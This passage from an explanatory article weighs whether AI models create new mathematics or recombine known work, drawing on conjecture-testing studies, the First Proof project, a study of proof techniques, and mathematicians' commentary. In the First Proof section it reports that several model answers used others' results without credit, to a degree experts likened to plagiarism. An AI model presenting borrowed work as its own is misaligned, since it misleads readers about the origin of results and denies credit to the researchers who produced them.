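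This is close to what the imitation view would predict for unsolved problems. The model takes standard examples from its training text and tests them on a new statement. This doesn't show that the models can't do more, because many of these conjectures were easy to refute. Jenne and colleagues point out that people publish conjectures nobody has attempted as well as ones they have tried hard to prove. A human specialist would also try the standard examples.

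On the harder problems in the third attempt, by contrast, five of the six counterexamples required a non-obvious change to a known construction. None of the verified counterexamples fell into the top category, which is for objects that can't be reduced to known ingredients. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the third attempt used a stronger model as well as harder problems. But the six cases fit the pattern in the Riemann proof, which combines known ingredients in a way that people find surprising.

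Some of the proofs relied heavily on existing work. Nine settled conjectures that other papers had already resolved, and others followed almost immediately from published theorems. The model could have found these papers, since it made a median of 18 web searches per conjecture during the first attempt. However, three of the nine proofs used a different argument from the published one. Later attempts had no web search but received notes from the first, so they still had some indirect access to the literature.

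Jenne and colleagues also counted the definitions that each answer introduced, as a rough sign of new concepts. Of the 125 answers that proposed a proof or a counterexample, 100 introduced none. This suggests that the models usually worked within the concepts they were given, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison, because mathematicians also prove many results without defining anything new.

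It is also hard to judge how close the failed attempts came to a solution. Unsuccessful answers from the first attempt contained a median of six statements with proofs, and the researchers who read them had the impression that a solution was close. But answers with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution at the next attempt. In one case, a later attempt concluded that a central inequality in the earlier notes was false. We would expect a good imitation of a research paper to contain a long list of plausible lemmas, so such a list is weak evidence of progress until someone checks the lemmas.

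### Do models find their own proofs?

A solved problem can also be new to a model if the person who solved it has kept the solution private. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute questions from their own research whose proofs they haven't published. Jenne and colleagues summarise the second batch, in which experts graded ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three other systems on ten questions. The experts gave at least one passing grade on at least seven of the questions.

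Because the contributors already had proofs, they could compare them with the machine's. On three problems, the machine's argument differed from the known solution. This is better evidence against copying than a correct answer alone, since a leaked solution would normally lead to the same argument. However, the experts also found that several answers used other people's results without credit, to a degree that would count as plagiarism in a human submission. These findings are compatible, because a new proof can still use many borrowed results.

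Existing competition problems allow another comparison, because people have often published several solutions to each. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 382 such problems and grouped them by technique. They then asked models to solve a problem by a particular technique, and counted an attempt as successful only if it was correct and used that technique. Separately, they had each model solve the same problem four times without specifying a method, to see how much its techniques varied.

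GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at following a requested technique. A model that had only learned to recite the most common solution should find this difficult, although it could have learned all the techniques from published solutions. Prompting also changed each aspect of proof style the researchers measured, though it often reduced accuracy and the models largely kept their characteristic styles. Neither result shows that a model can invent a technique, because the requested techniques all came from people.

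### Recombination, new concepts and the choice of questions

In a March 2026 interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao said mathematicians valued problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure that a solution would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The second possibility is a kind of recombination, and Alpöge's account of the proof seems to fit it. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both well known, but nobody had found a way to use one in place of the other.

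About five weeks before the announcement, Tao said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof. Forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10% chance that AI or people would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Either recombination can achieve far more than most experts believed, or the proof contains something more than recombination. A thorough human review of the central estimate should help decide which.

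Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who commented on the unit distance result, compared mathematics to a cathedral that people have built over centuries and that AI is helping them explore more fully. The comparison fits the results so far, because AI has found things no one had seen, such as the Jacobian counterexample, within mathematics that people had already built. Bloom also expected similar successes in many other areas, and they came within two months.

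Alberto goes further and argues that the models depend on human teaching even for their discoveries. One of OpenAI's August results settled a long-standing question in algebra by showing that a non-sofic group exists. He thinks the model could find this only because experts had first taught it to think in the language of mathematics. The model very likely did get the language and the concepts from people. It is much less clear that it got the steps of the proof from them, since it could also have learned those from its own checked attempts. Alberto himself gives the ease of checking as the main reason why mathematics was the first serious research field in which AI did so well.

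In August, Brown said that the model that produced OpenAI's ten results was not yet creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. He said this before the October release and the Riemann proof, and a chain of √X theta lifts may well turn out to be the start of a new theory. But people posed all the famous problems that AI systems solved, and the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues sampled also came from human papers.

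Claude's work on the zeta function in August is a partial exception. Someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it proved a theorem about a different question instead. Mathematicians prize the ability to find a more tractable problem inside a hopeless one. But this easier problem was already familiar, and people had been improving the bound for decades.
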